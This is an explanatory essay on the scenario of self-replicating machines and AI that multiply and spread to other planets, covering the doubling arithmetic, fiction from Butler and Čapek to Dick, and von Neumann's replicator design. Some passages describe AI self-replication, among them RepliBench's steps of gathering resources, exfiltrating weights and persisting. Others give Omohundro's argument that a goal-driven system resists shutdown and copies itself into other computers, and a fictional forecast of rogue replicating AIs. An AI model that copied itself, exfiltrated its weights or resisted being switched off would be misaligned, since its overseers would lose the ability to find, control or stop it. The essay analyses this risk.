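# Self-replicating artificial intelligence that multiplies and colonises planets: the geometric-growth scenario in fiction and in argument

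## What the scenario claims

According to the geometric-growth scenario, a machine mind that could copy itself would multiply until its copies outnumbered and replaced the population around them, and the copies would then spread to other planets. Storytellers have used versions of this scenario since the 1860s. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have since taken up parts of it, some as a warning and some as a plan.

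In the simplest form of the scenario, one machine on an inhabited planet runs a mind that can plan, mine and build. It spends a year building a second machine and loads a copy of its mind into it. Both machines do the same the next year, and the number keeps doubling every year. After ten years there are about a thousand machines, which the inhabitants may regard as a curiosity. After twenty years there are a million, and after thirty a billion. Three years later they outnumber the eight billion or so people now alive on Earth. The machines all use the planet's metal, land and power, and the inhabitants run short of all three. At some point in those years, a few of the machines build a ship and send it to another planet with one copy aboard, and the doubling starts again there.

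### Five premises and a conclusion

The story bundles several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. As an argument it runs:

1. It is possible to copy a machine mind whole, with nothing missing that the mind needs in order to work.
2. Each copy can make copies in its turn.
3. The copies multiply faster than any rival population, and faster than anyone can remove them.
4. They take over what the rival population lives on, such as its land, energy, materials or income.
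5. They can reach other planets and repeat the process there.

The scenario's conclusion is that, given enough time, a single self-replicating AI replaces the population of its own world with copies of itself, then does the same on one world after another.

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can in turn make copies. The engineer Eric Drexler showed why the copies' ability to replicate matters in a much-repeated illustration from 1986, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He imagined a machine smaller than a living cell, floating in a bottle of chemicals and building a copy of itself every thousand seconds. If only the original could build, ten hours would yield 36 new machines. If every copy could build too, ten hours would yield more than 68 billion, and in less than a day the machines would weigh a ton. Elsewhere,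 the survey uses the word "fertile" to mean that both the original and the copy can still replicate. Drexler estimated the thousand seconds by assuming that his hypothetical machine contained a billion atoms and could put a million of them in place each second. The gap between 36 and 68 billion after 36 rounds of copying is arithmetic, and holds for any replicator that keeps up a steady pace.

If the copies cannot make further copies, the original machine is just a factory, which may be useful or dangerous but adds to its output at a steady rate. If people can remove the replicators as fast as they spread, they are a nuisance of a kind computer users already know. Large numbers are also not enough for replacement. Bacteria vastly outnumber people but have not replaced them, because the two mostly live on different things. The machines become a threat only under the premise that they take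 over what their rivals live on. The premise about other planets is the easiest to drop, because the conclusion would still hold for one world.

### Doubling

In geometric growth, also called exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The doubling time is the time a population takes to become twice as large. If a population starts at N₀ and its doubling time T stays constant, its size after time t is N₀ × 2^(t/T).

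The table follows a single copy through thirty doublings at two speeds. One is Drexler's thousand seconds per doubling. The other is three days, in line with the "doubling time of days" that Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* for small AI models spreading across household devices. No small model in their tests could yet do this from end to end.

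| Doublings | Copies | Time elapsed at 1,000 seconds each | Time elapsed at 3 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 minutes | 3 days |
| 2 | 4 | 33 minutes | 6 days |
| 3 | 8 | 50 minutes | 9 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 30 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5 hours 33 minutes | 60 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 90 days |

The early rows are deceptive. If a planet has room for a billion copies, they fill about 0.1% of it after twenty of the thirty doublings and half of it after twenty-nine, so anyone who waits for signs of crowding has little time left to respond. A head start also makes surprisingly little difference. Beginning with a thousand copies instead of one saves ten doublings, or a month at three days per doubling.

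To hold the number of copies steady, somebody has to destroy half of them after each doubling, however many there are by then. With software, part of the difficulty is finding them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that safety researchers worry that once copies are running in places their creators do not know about, nobody can easily track them down or shut them off.

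Human populations have also grown geometrically for long stretches, but the scenario requires a much shorter doubling time. Human numbers took 48 years to double from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that a population of software could go through changes in a fraction of one human lifetime that would take humans several centuries. They add that this growth would last only until other constraints limited it. Some constraint always limits such growth. Starting from a single copy, about 266 doublings would produce more copies than the observable universe has atoms, and at three days per doubling that would take little more than two years.

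### Copying software, building machines, converting others

"Copying itself" can mean three different things, and discussions of the scenario often shift between them. A program may install itself on existing computers, a machine may build another machine out of raw matter, or a mind may rewrite other minds or bodies into copies of itself. Evidence that one of these is possible does little to show whether the other two are.

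Copying software is the easiest part of the scenario to picture, because people do it every day. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so anyone who has the file can copy it. Shulman and Bostrom count fast, exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available". That proviso is important because a program depends on computers that somebody else has built, powered and connected, much as a virus can copy itself only by taking over the machinery of a cell.

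What counts as a complete copy depends on the kind of AI. For a present-day AI model, the essential part is the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench replication tests, divide replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of wherever their owner keeps them, installing them on other computers, and staying there for long periods. Some AI agents could replicate by copying much less. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents whose character and instructions fit into a small set of text files, while a separate language model does their thinking. Such an agent spreads by copying only the text files. It doesn't copy the language model, so if the company running that model cuts off access, every copy that relies on it stops at once.

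Software copying needs the premises about whole copies and fertile copies. It also makes rapid multiplication plausible, since nobody has to build anything while unused computers remain. It gives much less support to the rest of the argument. A program that occupies a computer deprives the owner of that computer, but it does not deprive a population of food and land. To do that, the copies would have to act through machines they control or through markets. Shulman and Bostrom sketch the market route, in which competition among cheap digital minds could push wages below what a human needs to survive. A program also cannot install itself on a planet that has no computers.

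A replicator that builds machines from raw matter does not depend on other people's hardware, but it has to find ores or chemicals, refine them, make all its own parts and power the whole process. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-replicating machines, describes a concept that the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse introduced in 1967. Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything outside a replicator that it relies on, including energy, raw materials, tools, information and ready-made parts. A replicator with a simpler frame is more independent.

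By that measure, many machines that copy themselves are less impressive than they sound. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a design from the company Zyvex in which one tiny robotic arm assembles a second, the two assemble two more, and the number keeps doubling until arms cover the available surfaces. The growth is geometric, but somebody has to make the miniature parts beforehand and place each one exactly where an arm will reach for it, so the process depends on a parts factory and a technician.

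A replicator of this kind need not have a mind. Drexler's ran on a tape of instructions and, at most, a simple computer. It has to copy both its whole body and its instructions, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann solved in principle in the 1940s. If the builder does have a mind, the two kinds of copying combine, since each new body is also a new computer for the software to run on. The full scenario needs this version, and all five premises apply to it in their most demanding form. It is also the only one of the three that can start on an empty planet. Taylor and Dorin recount that the physicist Frank Tipler emphasised this in 1980, arguing that once one self-reproducing machine arrives in another solar system, everything there becomes available to whoever controls the machine.

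A mind could also multiply by converting other minds into copies of itself. The nearest thing in nature is the prion, a misfolded protein that multiplies by turning normal proteins into more of its own kind. Each conversion would add one copy and remove one rival. The premise about taking over what the rivals live on would no longer be needed, because the rivals themselves are the raw material. Conversion would stop when nobody was left to convert. Starting from one converter, with each making one convert per round, that would take 33 rounds on Earth. Machines on another planet could convert its inhabitants, if it had any, but they would have to get there by some other means.

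The weak point is the premise about whole copies, which must now include writing a mind into a medium that already holds a different one. This is not hard for software agents made of text files, since overwriting the files replaces the agent. For a human brain it is pure assumption, because nobody has a method for writing a machine's mind into living tissue, and faster computers alone would not provide one.

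### Why the argument needs no malice

None of the five premises involves hatred, ambition or even awareness of the population that loses out. A replicator only needs to copy itself and use resources to do so.

The simplest cases involve no goals. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs competed for memory and processor time to copy themselves, with occasional errors. Taylor and Dorin report that faster and more efficient copiers evolved, and so did parasites, programs too short to reproduce alone that used their neighbours' code to do it. Programs that copied well became common, and the rest died out because space was limited.

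A system with goals can work out that copying itself would help achieve them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this with an imagined chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in 2008. The robot is highly capable and chooses whichever actions will lead to the most chess. It cannot play while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More matter, energy, space and time would allow more chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives no weight to harm to others. Omohundro expected such a robot to break into other computers and copy itself there. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that copying is useful because a system with many copies loses little when one is destroyed, and even less if the copies are widely scattered.

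This is a deduction about an idealised agent that acts as though it were maximising a numerical score over possible outcomes. Real AI systems may or may not come close to that. The deduction also assumes that more copies would help achieve the agent's goal. Omohundro claimed this for "almost all goals", but a robot whose goal was to win one game next Tuesday could use a few spare copies as insurance and would have no obvious use for a billion. The scenario therefore needs either a goal that further copies always serve or a process like the one in Tierra, in which the copiers that happen to keep going fill the space.

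People's demand for digital labour could drive the growth. Shulman and Bostrom point out that manufacturers can keep building hardware for digital minds as long as the minds' work pays for it, in which case the growth is geometric even if no mind tries to copy itself. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, lists several factors that could quickly produce a large digital population, including economic demand, cheap duplication and the possibility that digital minds would have a robust motivation to replicate.

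Some people look forward to the last premise. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky considers a vast population of digital people running on computers across the galaxy, and thinks their lives could go very well or very badly. In February 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be "capable of building civilization by itself on any viable planet", as Finviz reported. His robots would need nearly everything the scenario's machines need. The two cases differ in whether anyone already lives on the planet and in who decides when the building stops.

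Scenarios written as warnings often rely little on malice. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast, describes AI systems that copy themselves without human oversight from the middle of 2026 and number about 100,000 by November. Reaching that number from a single ancestor would take just under seventeen doublings. Of these systems, 70 per cent are trying to earn money, and they need computers to run on as much as the 3 per cent that set out to destroy. Another 20 per cent are engaged in cyberwarfare, and 7 per cent have miscellaneous aims.

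## Stories of machines that breed and replace their makers

Writers had published most parts of the scenario before anyone tried to build a replicator, but few stories contain all five premises. In some stories machines multiply without harming people, while in others they exterminate people and then find that they cannot multiply. Writers most often leave out the copying of a whole mind.

### From Paley's watch to Butler's clover

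In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley imagined finding a watch that could make another watch like itself. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, identify this as the first extended discussion of an artificial machine that reproduces. Paley used it to argue for the existence of God, since the first watch in the series would still need a designer. His watches were exact copies, and their number made no difference to his argument. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein has begun to make a mate for his creature when it occurs to him that the pair might have children and that "a race of devils" might threaten the human species. The creature is flesh rather than machinery, but Frankenstein sees that a growing population of such creatures would be a different danger from a single one.

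In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler was a young Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand, and he had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He wrote that machines had developed much faster than any animal or plant, going from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and he thought people were creating their own successors. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines one day what intellect had done for people.

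Butler expects the machines to keep people as domestic animals rather than massacre them, and to treat them well, because machines need people to fuel them, mend them and build their young. He writes that the building "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. He proposes destroying every machine at once, and says that readers who call this impossible show that they are already slaves.

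It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant the letter. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the nineteenth-century chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, commentators disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin or criticising him. In 1865 he published another letter, which treated machines as extra limbs of the human body instead of a rival species.

Butler returned to the rival species in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people long ago destroyed nearly all their modern machinery. Three chapters give the treatise that persuaded them, which includes a reply to the objection that machines have no reproductive system. Butler argues that any machine that systematically makes another machine has one, even if people make it do so. Red clover needs bees to reproduce, and nobody concludes that clover cannot reproduce. The bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and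 people could be part of the machines'. Butler also answers the objection that machines do not produce their own kind, since the machine that makes a thimble is not a thimble. He replies that a butterfly does not produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly.

Butler's example of the butterfly, which lays an egg rather than producing another butterfly directly, is a good answer to the objection that machines do not make machines of their own kind. He also compared a complicated machine to a city. On that view, a whole industry may reproduce even if no single machine in it can copy itself. Taylor and Dorin put forward much the same idea as a practical possibility, in which a group of different machines can together build every machine in the group.

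Butler compared machines, which need people to reproduce, to red clover, which needs bees. Such clover dies out where there are no bees, so machines that depend on people in the same way can multiply alongside them but cannot outlive them. Butler had shown how machines might come to dominate people, but to replace people, machines would also have to reproduce without human help.

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867 that imagined machines reproducing without human help. He suggested that a thinking machine might build others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that the ones best at finding fuel would keep going longest. The paper was not printed until 1994. George Eliot reached a much larger public in 1879 with "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, her narrator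 expects machines to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put people out of work, beginning with the less skilled and ending with the most intellectual, until people die out and machines without consciousness replace them. Butler thought she had taken the idea from *Erewhon*. If she did, she made an important change. Butler's machines look after people because they need them to reproduce, and hers no longer have that reason.

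### The formula in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot". On a remote island, the company Rossum's Universal Robots mixes artificial living matter in vats, spins nerves and veins in a mill, and puts the parts together on an assembly line. A handful of human managers run the company, and robots do the rest of the work. The company ships 15,000 robots a day and advertises them as the cheapest workforce available. Dennis G. Jerz (1999) remarks in *RUR*, his guide to the play, that the robots are closer to products of genetic engineering than to metal machines.

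The factory in Čapek's play makes a great many robots, but their number does not grow geometrically, because robots build robots only in the sense that they staff the factory. At 15,000 a day the company would make about five and a half million a year, and since even the best robots wear out after twenty years, no more than about 110 million could be at work at once. Nearly two billion people were alive when Čapek wrote the play. The robots need help to win, so he has governments buy them as soldiers and has women all over the world stop having babies. A servant blames the lack of births on God's anger, the builder Alquist blames it on a life of idle pleasure, and the head of research thinks nature has no further need of people.

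The rebellion begins with Helena, the managing director's wife, who believes that robots have souls and persuades a scientist to make some of them more like people. One of these, Radius, says he wants to be the master of people. When the robots surround the factory, the only thing the managers can hope to bargain with is old Rossum's written formula for living matter, which is needed to make more robots. But Helena has burnt it, hoping to end robot production. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Radius claims the stars as well as the Earth, and demands "more space for robots".

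In the last act, the victorious robots are dying out. They can make anything except more robots, and when they try, their machines produce only lumps of meat. They work longer hours and have run out of room to store the goods they are making for a next generation they cannot produce. One of their leaders promises a thousand steam-powered machines and millions of robots, which would fully realise the geometric-growth scenario, but he lacks the formula for making them. At the end of Čapek's play, two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

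Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots, and Jerz quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Still, his play contains one precise idea about replication, that a robot does not carry the instructions for making a robot. Their makers keep the formula in a safe. Taylor and Dorin compare this formula to DNA, which an animal carries in almost every cell.

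### The American magazines

Cheap American science-fiction magazines took up the theme in the 1920s, and machines that reproduce soon became a stock subject. Taylor and Dorin begin their account of the magazines with S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which *Weird Tales* printed in 1929. Wright's machines learn to service themselves, then to reproduce, then to design their own offspring, and humans go extinct. Wright presents this as the next stage of evolution. Like Butler, he thought only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could prevent it.

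John W. Campbell was more hopeful about the machines, though not about the people. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people live contentedly alongside machines that can reproduce, until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a better machine to fight them, which leads to an even better one, and the last of these drives the invaders off after the last humans have died. In "The Machine" (1935), a machine looks after a human-like race so well that they can no longer look after themselves, and it leaves the planet for their own good. Campbell cared more about how much the machines improved than about how many there were. Neither story includes the premise that machines take over the resources people live on.

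Other magazine writers explored single premises. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), three robots from a distant planet visit Earth and are surprised to learn that people made their ancestors. The people had died on the voyage out, and the robots had settled an uninhabited planet and multiplied without them. In Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), robots have outlived humankind but cannot work out how to build successors before they corrode. In A. E. van Vogt's "M 33 in Andromeda" (1943), human explorers defeat a hostile intelligence the size of a galaxy by building a self-reproducing machine that manufactures torpedoes, because a factory with a steady output could not have made enough.

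### Philip K. Dick's factories

Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) takes place six years into a war between the Soviet Union and a Western bloc whose governments and industry have fled to the Moon. Underground factories on Earth make small bladed robots that the soldiers call claws. The factories are too dangerous for anyone to go near, and they begin to design new models on their own. The new models look human. One is a wounded soldier on a crutch, and another is a small boy called David, clutching a teddy bear. Soldiers take pity on one and let it into their bunker, and it opens the door to hundreds of identical machines. An American officer, Major Hendricks, walks beside a David for hours, believing it is a stunted child.

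Hendricks wonders whether the machines are "the race to come after man". A soldier from the other side tells him they are only machines with a job. At the end Hendricks, too badly hurt to resist, gives a young woman named Tasso the only escape rocket and directions to the Moon base. Then he sees a line of identical Tassos coming towards him across the ash.

The ending is frightening because one machine in a bunker has always been enough to bring it down. But those machines let in others that were waiting outside, and none are waiting on the Moon. Tasso cannot build more either, because claws are made in factories and no claw in the story builds a factory. This matches the case in Drexler's bottle illustration where only the original can build. To multiply on the Moon, Tasso would have to seize the human industry there and use it to make copies of herself.

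Two years later, Dick's "Autofac" made the factory itself multiply. During a war, engineers built a network of automatic factories to keep the population supplied. The war is over and the survivors want to run their own affairs, but the network keeps using up the world's raw materials to deliver goods they no longer want. When some of them wreck a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. They discover that the system responds to complaints, so they report that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a phrase they invented to be meaningless. The factory sends a machine to investigate. It can converse, but they cannot persuade it to shut the network down.

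They then trick neighbouring factories into fighting over scarce materials. The factories destroy one another, and the plan seems to have worked. But in the ruins the men find a hidden level still running and firing out metal seeds, each containing the machinery for a miniature factory. In 1955, Dick had imagined what engineers now call a "seed factory", the smallest package of machines that can build a full factory from local materials. Taylor and Dorin describe the closing image as the launch of the seeds into space.

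The writer Tom Disch called the story one of science fiction's earliest warnings about ecology. In a 1976 note, reprinted on the reference site Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick said he had been thinking that fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things. Both readings fit the story. The factories never turn against anyone, but they strip the planet to supply its inhabitants. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, they have a reason to keep themselves in existence.

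"Autofac" comes closest of these early works to the full argument, as a comparison premise by premise makes clear:

| Work | Is a whole mind copied? | Can the copies make copies? | Do they outgrow people? | Do they take what people live on? | Do they reach other planets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Among the Machines* | No | Only with human help | Yes | No, they keep people as servants | No |
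| "Shadows of the Coming Race" | No, the machines are unconscious | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting with jobs | No |
| *R.U.R.* | No, the factory makes each robot afresh | Not without the formula | Only because births stop | They kill people instead | Only as a boast |
| *Second Variety* | Each model is identical | No, factories make them all | Yes | They kill people instead | One rocket to the Moon |
| "Autofac" | The factory is, controls included | Yes | Yes | Yes, raw materials | At the very end |

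### Machines without makers

In many stories after 1960, the makers have disappeared before the plot begins, and the machines have been multiplying for so long that they look like part of nature. In Poul Anderson's "Epilogue" (1962), human travellers return to an Earth where people have long been extinct. Factory barges that took minerals from seawater and built more barges kept working after people died out, and their descendants have evolved into an ecosystem of metal organisms.

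In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship's crew lands on a desert planet where the robots of a vanished civilisation have been competing with one another for a very long time. The large, clever robots have lost to machines the size of insects. These are almost mindless individually, but they gather in clouds that can wipe the memory of any person or machine that threatens them. Lem's replicators lost their intelligence because small, simple machines needed less energy, whereas most versions of the scenario assume that a replicator benefits from a powerful mind. The machines have driven animal life off the land, but they never leave the planet, and the human crew eventually departs.

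James P. Hogan took his idea for *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983) from a NASA study of automated space manufacturing. An alien factory ship, damaged by radiation, lands on Saturn's moon Titan and starts building factories from garbled instructions. The errors pass from one generation to the next, and a million years later Titan has mechanical forests, mechanical animals and robots with kings and priests. The machines displace no one, since Titan was uninhabited when the ship arrived.

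In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, automated warships called berserkers, left over from a forgotten war, have orders to destroy all life. They repair themselves, build more of their kind and travel from star to star, and human fleets can barely hold them off. But they reproduce only to keep up the attack, and the plot would work without reproduction if there were enough ships at the start.

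Multiplication is the main event in Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). A dark spot spreads across Jupiter and turns out to be made of black monoliths whose number keeps doubling. They consume the planet and compress it until it ignites as a small star. Whoever sent them wanted to give light and warmth to the primitive life on Jupiter's moon Europa. The process kills all the creatures that float in Jupiter's clouds, although the senders bore them no ill will.

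In later stories, the multiplication often starts with ordinary carelessness. In John Sladek's comic novel *The Reproductive System* (1968), a failing doll company takes government money to develop machines that eat metal and reproduce, and the machines get loose. In the computer game *Star Control II* (1992), the Slylandro, gentle creatures who cannot leave their gas planet, buy a space probe that can copy itself. To explore faster, they make copying its top priority. The probes greet each ship they meet with a message of peace, then break the ship up for raw materials. In Tony Ballantyne's *Recursion* (2004), a young entrepreneur illegally sets self-replicating machines to build a city on a remote planet and returns to find a swarm of machinery where the city should be. The Slylandro and the entrepreneur both wanted the copying but failed to say when it should stop or what it should leave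 alone, and none of the machines in these three stories rebels.

### How the stories stop the growth

Writers who start a doubling usually have to stop it, and most of their methods would work less well outside a story.

The simplest way to stop the machines is to let them run out of material, as happens in Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958). An inventor releases one self-copying metal crab on a desert island that he and his companions have stocked with metal. He wants the crabs to multiply, run short and fight, so that the struggle will breed a better weapon. The crabs eat one another and get bigger, until a single enormous crab remains without the metal or energy to copy itself. It detects the metal in the inventor's false teeth and kills him. Exhaustion is the only method people can rely on completely, but it works only once the supplies are gone, which happens early on an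 island stocked by boat. The people in "Autofac" share a planet with the machines and need the same supplies, so they are trying to prevent exhaustion.

Rivalry between machines looks more promising. The men in "Autofac" deliberately start a war between factories, and Hendricks dies slightly comforted because the Tassos carry a bomb that one variety has designed for use against the others. Such fighting could delay the replicators, but to stop them it would have to destroy machines as fast as they multiply, and the winners would still remain. It also risks breeding better replicators. Dneprov's inventor counted on competition to produce a more dangerous crab, and Lem's clouds are the survivors of a very long competition. In Tierra, too, rivalry changed which programs filled the memory but did not empty it.

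Stopping the machines with a command would be cleaner. Once the Slylandro understand what has gone wrong, they give the player a code that makes a probe destroy itself. This works only if every copy receives the command and obeys it. If there are a billion copies and one in a million ignores it, a thousand survive, and after twenty doublings there are about a billion again. If the survivors pass on whatever made them ignore the command, it will not work a second time. In *Second Variety*, soldiers wear wrist tabs whose radiation disables the claws, but the tabs stop protecting them once the factories build models with lead linings. A command is more dependable when the machines copy themselves exactly and cannot alter their own design. Clarke's monoliths, unlike the Slylandro's probes, need no outside command because their task has an end. Real machines could stop the same way if their designers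 could specify a job with an end and the copies kept to it.

Some stories depend on a flaw in the machine. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), an enormous machine supports all of humanity underground, and it collapses when its repair apparatus breaks down, because nothing exists to repair that apparatus. Replicators that are exact copies of each other would share their weaknesses, so one flaw might in principle stop them all. The flaw would have to be delayed, however, because one that acted at once would have prevented the growth. If it struck only some of the copies, the rest would replace them. In Hogan's novel, copying errors instead produce new kinds of machine.

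In *R.U.R.*, Helena burns the only manuscript of the formula for making robots, and the robots cannot multiply without it because none of them knows what it says. An AI program that carries all its own files has no equivalent document to destroy. The method would work better against agents that copy only their text files and depend on a company's language model. In the play, the robots still kill nearly everyone before the loss of the formula stops them from multiplying.

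Butler wanted people to act while the machines still needed them, but he saw that they probably would not, because machines become harder to give up as they become more useful. Victor Frankenstein acts even earlier, tearing the creature's unfinished mate to pieces while only one creature exists. The creature murders Victor's closest friend and his bride in revenge, but it never reproduces.

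## How a machine could make another of itself

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, John von Neumann answered two long-standing objections to the idea that a machine could build another as good as itself. The first is that machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, since an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars can make an assembly line. The second is that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study that designed a self-copying factory for the Moon, also discusses both objections and rejects them.

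### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann agreed that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, but he pointed out that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and that their descendants have become more complicated over the course of evolution. He proposed that a machine with more than a certain number of parts, organised in the right way, can make its equal or better, while a machine with fewer parts can make only simpler machines. He guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

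To work out how a self-reproducing machine should be organised, John von Neumann imagined one floating in a container among an unlimited supply of spare parts. In a 1948 version he described eight kinds of part. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a tool that welds parts together and a tool that separates them. The machine identifies the parts that bump into it by testing them, for example by checking whether a part passes on a signal, as a signalling part does and a girder does not. He left the question of fuel for later.

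The machine works from a description in binary code. Von Neumann pictured this as a chain of girders, in which a side-piece stands for one and a missing side-piece for zero. Three units use the chain:

- The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies, and uses up the description as it works.
- The copier, B, takes any description and turns it into two identical ones.
- The controller, C, starts the other two in the right order and releases the finished product.

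If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, the trick is to let X be the machine itself, A + B + C. Reproduction then takes three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the single description φ(A + B + C) into two.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which uses up one description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and cuts it loose.

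The new machine has everything its parent started with, so it can build another. The parent, however, has given away its only description. Each machine could therefore have just one offspring, and the total would rise by one per round, as it does in Drexler's bottle when only the original can build. Von Neumann's editor, Arthur Burks, noted that this can be fixed by making three copies of the description instead of two. The parent then keeps one, and the number of machines doubles every round.

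### One description, used twice

The endless regress disappears because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three units. It does not have to describe itself, because the constructor never builds the new machine's description. The copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. Freitas and Merkle call this double use the key to avoiding the paradox. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) cautions against saying that the description copies itself, because the copier does the copying.

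Von Neumann argued that he had not defined the machine in terms of itself, because he had defined all three units to work for any X before he chose a particular X. Living cells turned out to use the same arrangement. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and it also copies the DNA, without interpreting it, for the daughter cell.

A machine could copy itself without a ready-made description, though having one is convenient. Von Neumann considered a machine that would examine an object and copy it directly, but thought this would be harder. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so an inspecting machine can easily lose track of which ones it has recorded, whereas a description arranged as a chain has only one path to follow. In the 1970s Richard Laing designed theoretical machines that reproduce by inspection. In one design, two machines take turns reading and duplicating each other.

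Von Neumann's design also allows for evolution. If the description includes a fourth unit, D, which does some other job, the machine builds a D along with each copy of itself. A random change to the parent's own constructor, copier or controller will usually stop it reproducing properly, but a change to the description passes to the offspring. A change to the instructions for one of the three essential units will probably make the offspring sterile, while a change to the instructions for D produces offspring that have an altered D, reproduce normally and pass the alteration on. Natural selection can then favour some versions of D over others. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, this capacity for evolution was his real aim. He thought the replication of crystals was trivial because crystals do not become more complex.

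Von Neumann's machine among the spare parts was an informal sketch. To get a proof, he followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stan Ulam and moved the problem to an infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern of squares that can extend an arm into blank squares and build any pattern there, including a copy of itself. On this grid, as NASA points out, even construction is a form of information processing, and moving an object means deleting it in one place and re-creating it in another.

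The proof answers the logical objections but does not show where a real machine would get its parts. Von Neumann said that by assuming a supply of parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and that it might be the more important half.

### Closure and the frame

A self-replicating factory poses what engineers call the problem of closure. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that the factory can supply without outside help. If closure is ignored, even a very simple machine can count as self-replicating. The NASA team imagined a robot that replicates by inserting a fuse into another robot, which is complete except for the fuse. Such a robot reproduces in seconds, but only if someone else supplies the nearly complete robots.

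Konrad Zuse approached the same problem through what he called the "frame", which is everything that the replicator gets from its surroundings. He came to the subject from manufacturing. *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems*, a page from his archive, dates his interest to 1957, when he envisioned a universal factory that would take in raw materials and energy and could make its own means of production. He returned to the idea in *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* ("On self-reproducing systems") (Zuse, 1967). *More Recent Developments* explains that he hoped to shrink the frame by using a small range of standard parts, and that he was willing to leave the control system outside the machine. Von Neumann had done roughly the opposite, working out the information and leaving the parts to be supplied from outside. Zuse began building an automatic assembly machine, the SRS72, but gave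 it up in 1974, apparently before it worked.

Every replicator needs a frame. Even a factory with complete closure would take in ore and sunlight, just as a rabbit takes in grass and air. The important difference is how much work someone else has already done on the things the frame supplies. Nobody has worked on the ore, whereas a robot supplied complete except for a fuse has had nearly all the work done on it.

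### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980 a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara spent about ten weeks on the practical side of the problem and designed a 100-ton seed factory, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Robots would spend the first year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across. The factory would then produce 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy, using about 1.7 megawatts of solar power.

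Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul it to a chemical plant, which would use hydrofluoric acid to help extract the elements. A casting robot would make plaster moulds for metal parts, lasers would finish the castings, and other robots would assemble the parts. Five paving robots would extend the factory floor by melting soil with focused sunlight, and a roof of solar cells would spread above it.

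The team first chose round figures of 100 tons and one year, partly because they seemed achievable, and then checked whether a design could meet them. Its estimates for the components totalled between 63 and 146 tons, and the power requirement ranged from about half a megawatt to 11.5 megawatts. The report calls its numbers "only crude estimates".

According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information, since people on Earth could do some of the controlling. In theory, then, the factory would need no parts from Earth once the seed had landed. The report also mentions closure of 90 to 96 per cent, but this figure comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to replicate. Those factories would import the remaining 4 to 10 per cent as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make,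 such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. One study of space manufacturing on the National Space Society's website describes a factory that would make solar power satellites from roughly 90 per cent lunar material, and import whatever the Moon lacked or a factory in space could not easily make.

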